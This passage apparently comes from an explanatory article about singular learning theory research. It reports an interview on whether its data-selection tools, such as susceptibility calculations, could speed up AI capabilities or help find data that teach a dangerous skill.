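Better tools for choosing data could also make models more capable. When Filan asked about this, Murfet said the risk depended on what was holding AI progress back. If companies needed a deep theoretical insight to continue, SLT might supply it and help them build more dangerous systems. If they could reach dangerous capabilities without much theory, SLT would add little risk, and its benefit to alignment could be large. Murfet thought capabilities had needed almost no theory until then, but said the group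 would have to reconsider if progress stalled and theory seemed likely to restart it.

The rapid progress since 2024 fits the view that companies can advance without SLT. But SLT's tools could still speed up training, even without a deep theoretical breakthrough. In the percolation experiment, researchers used susceptibilities to choose data that helped a transformer learn the task faster. A developer could use the same calculation, with a measure of a dangerous skill as the observable, to find data that teach the skill, either to train on or to remove.
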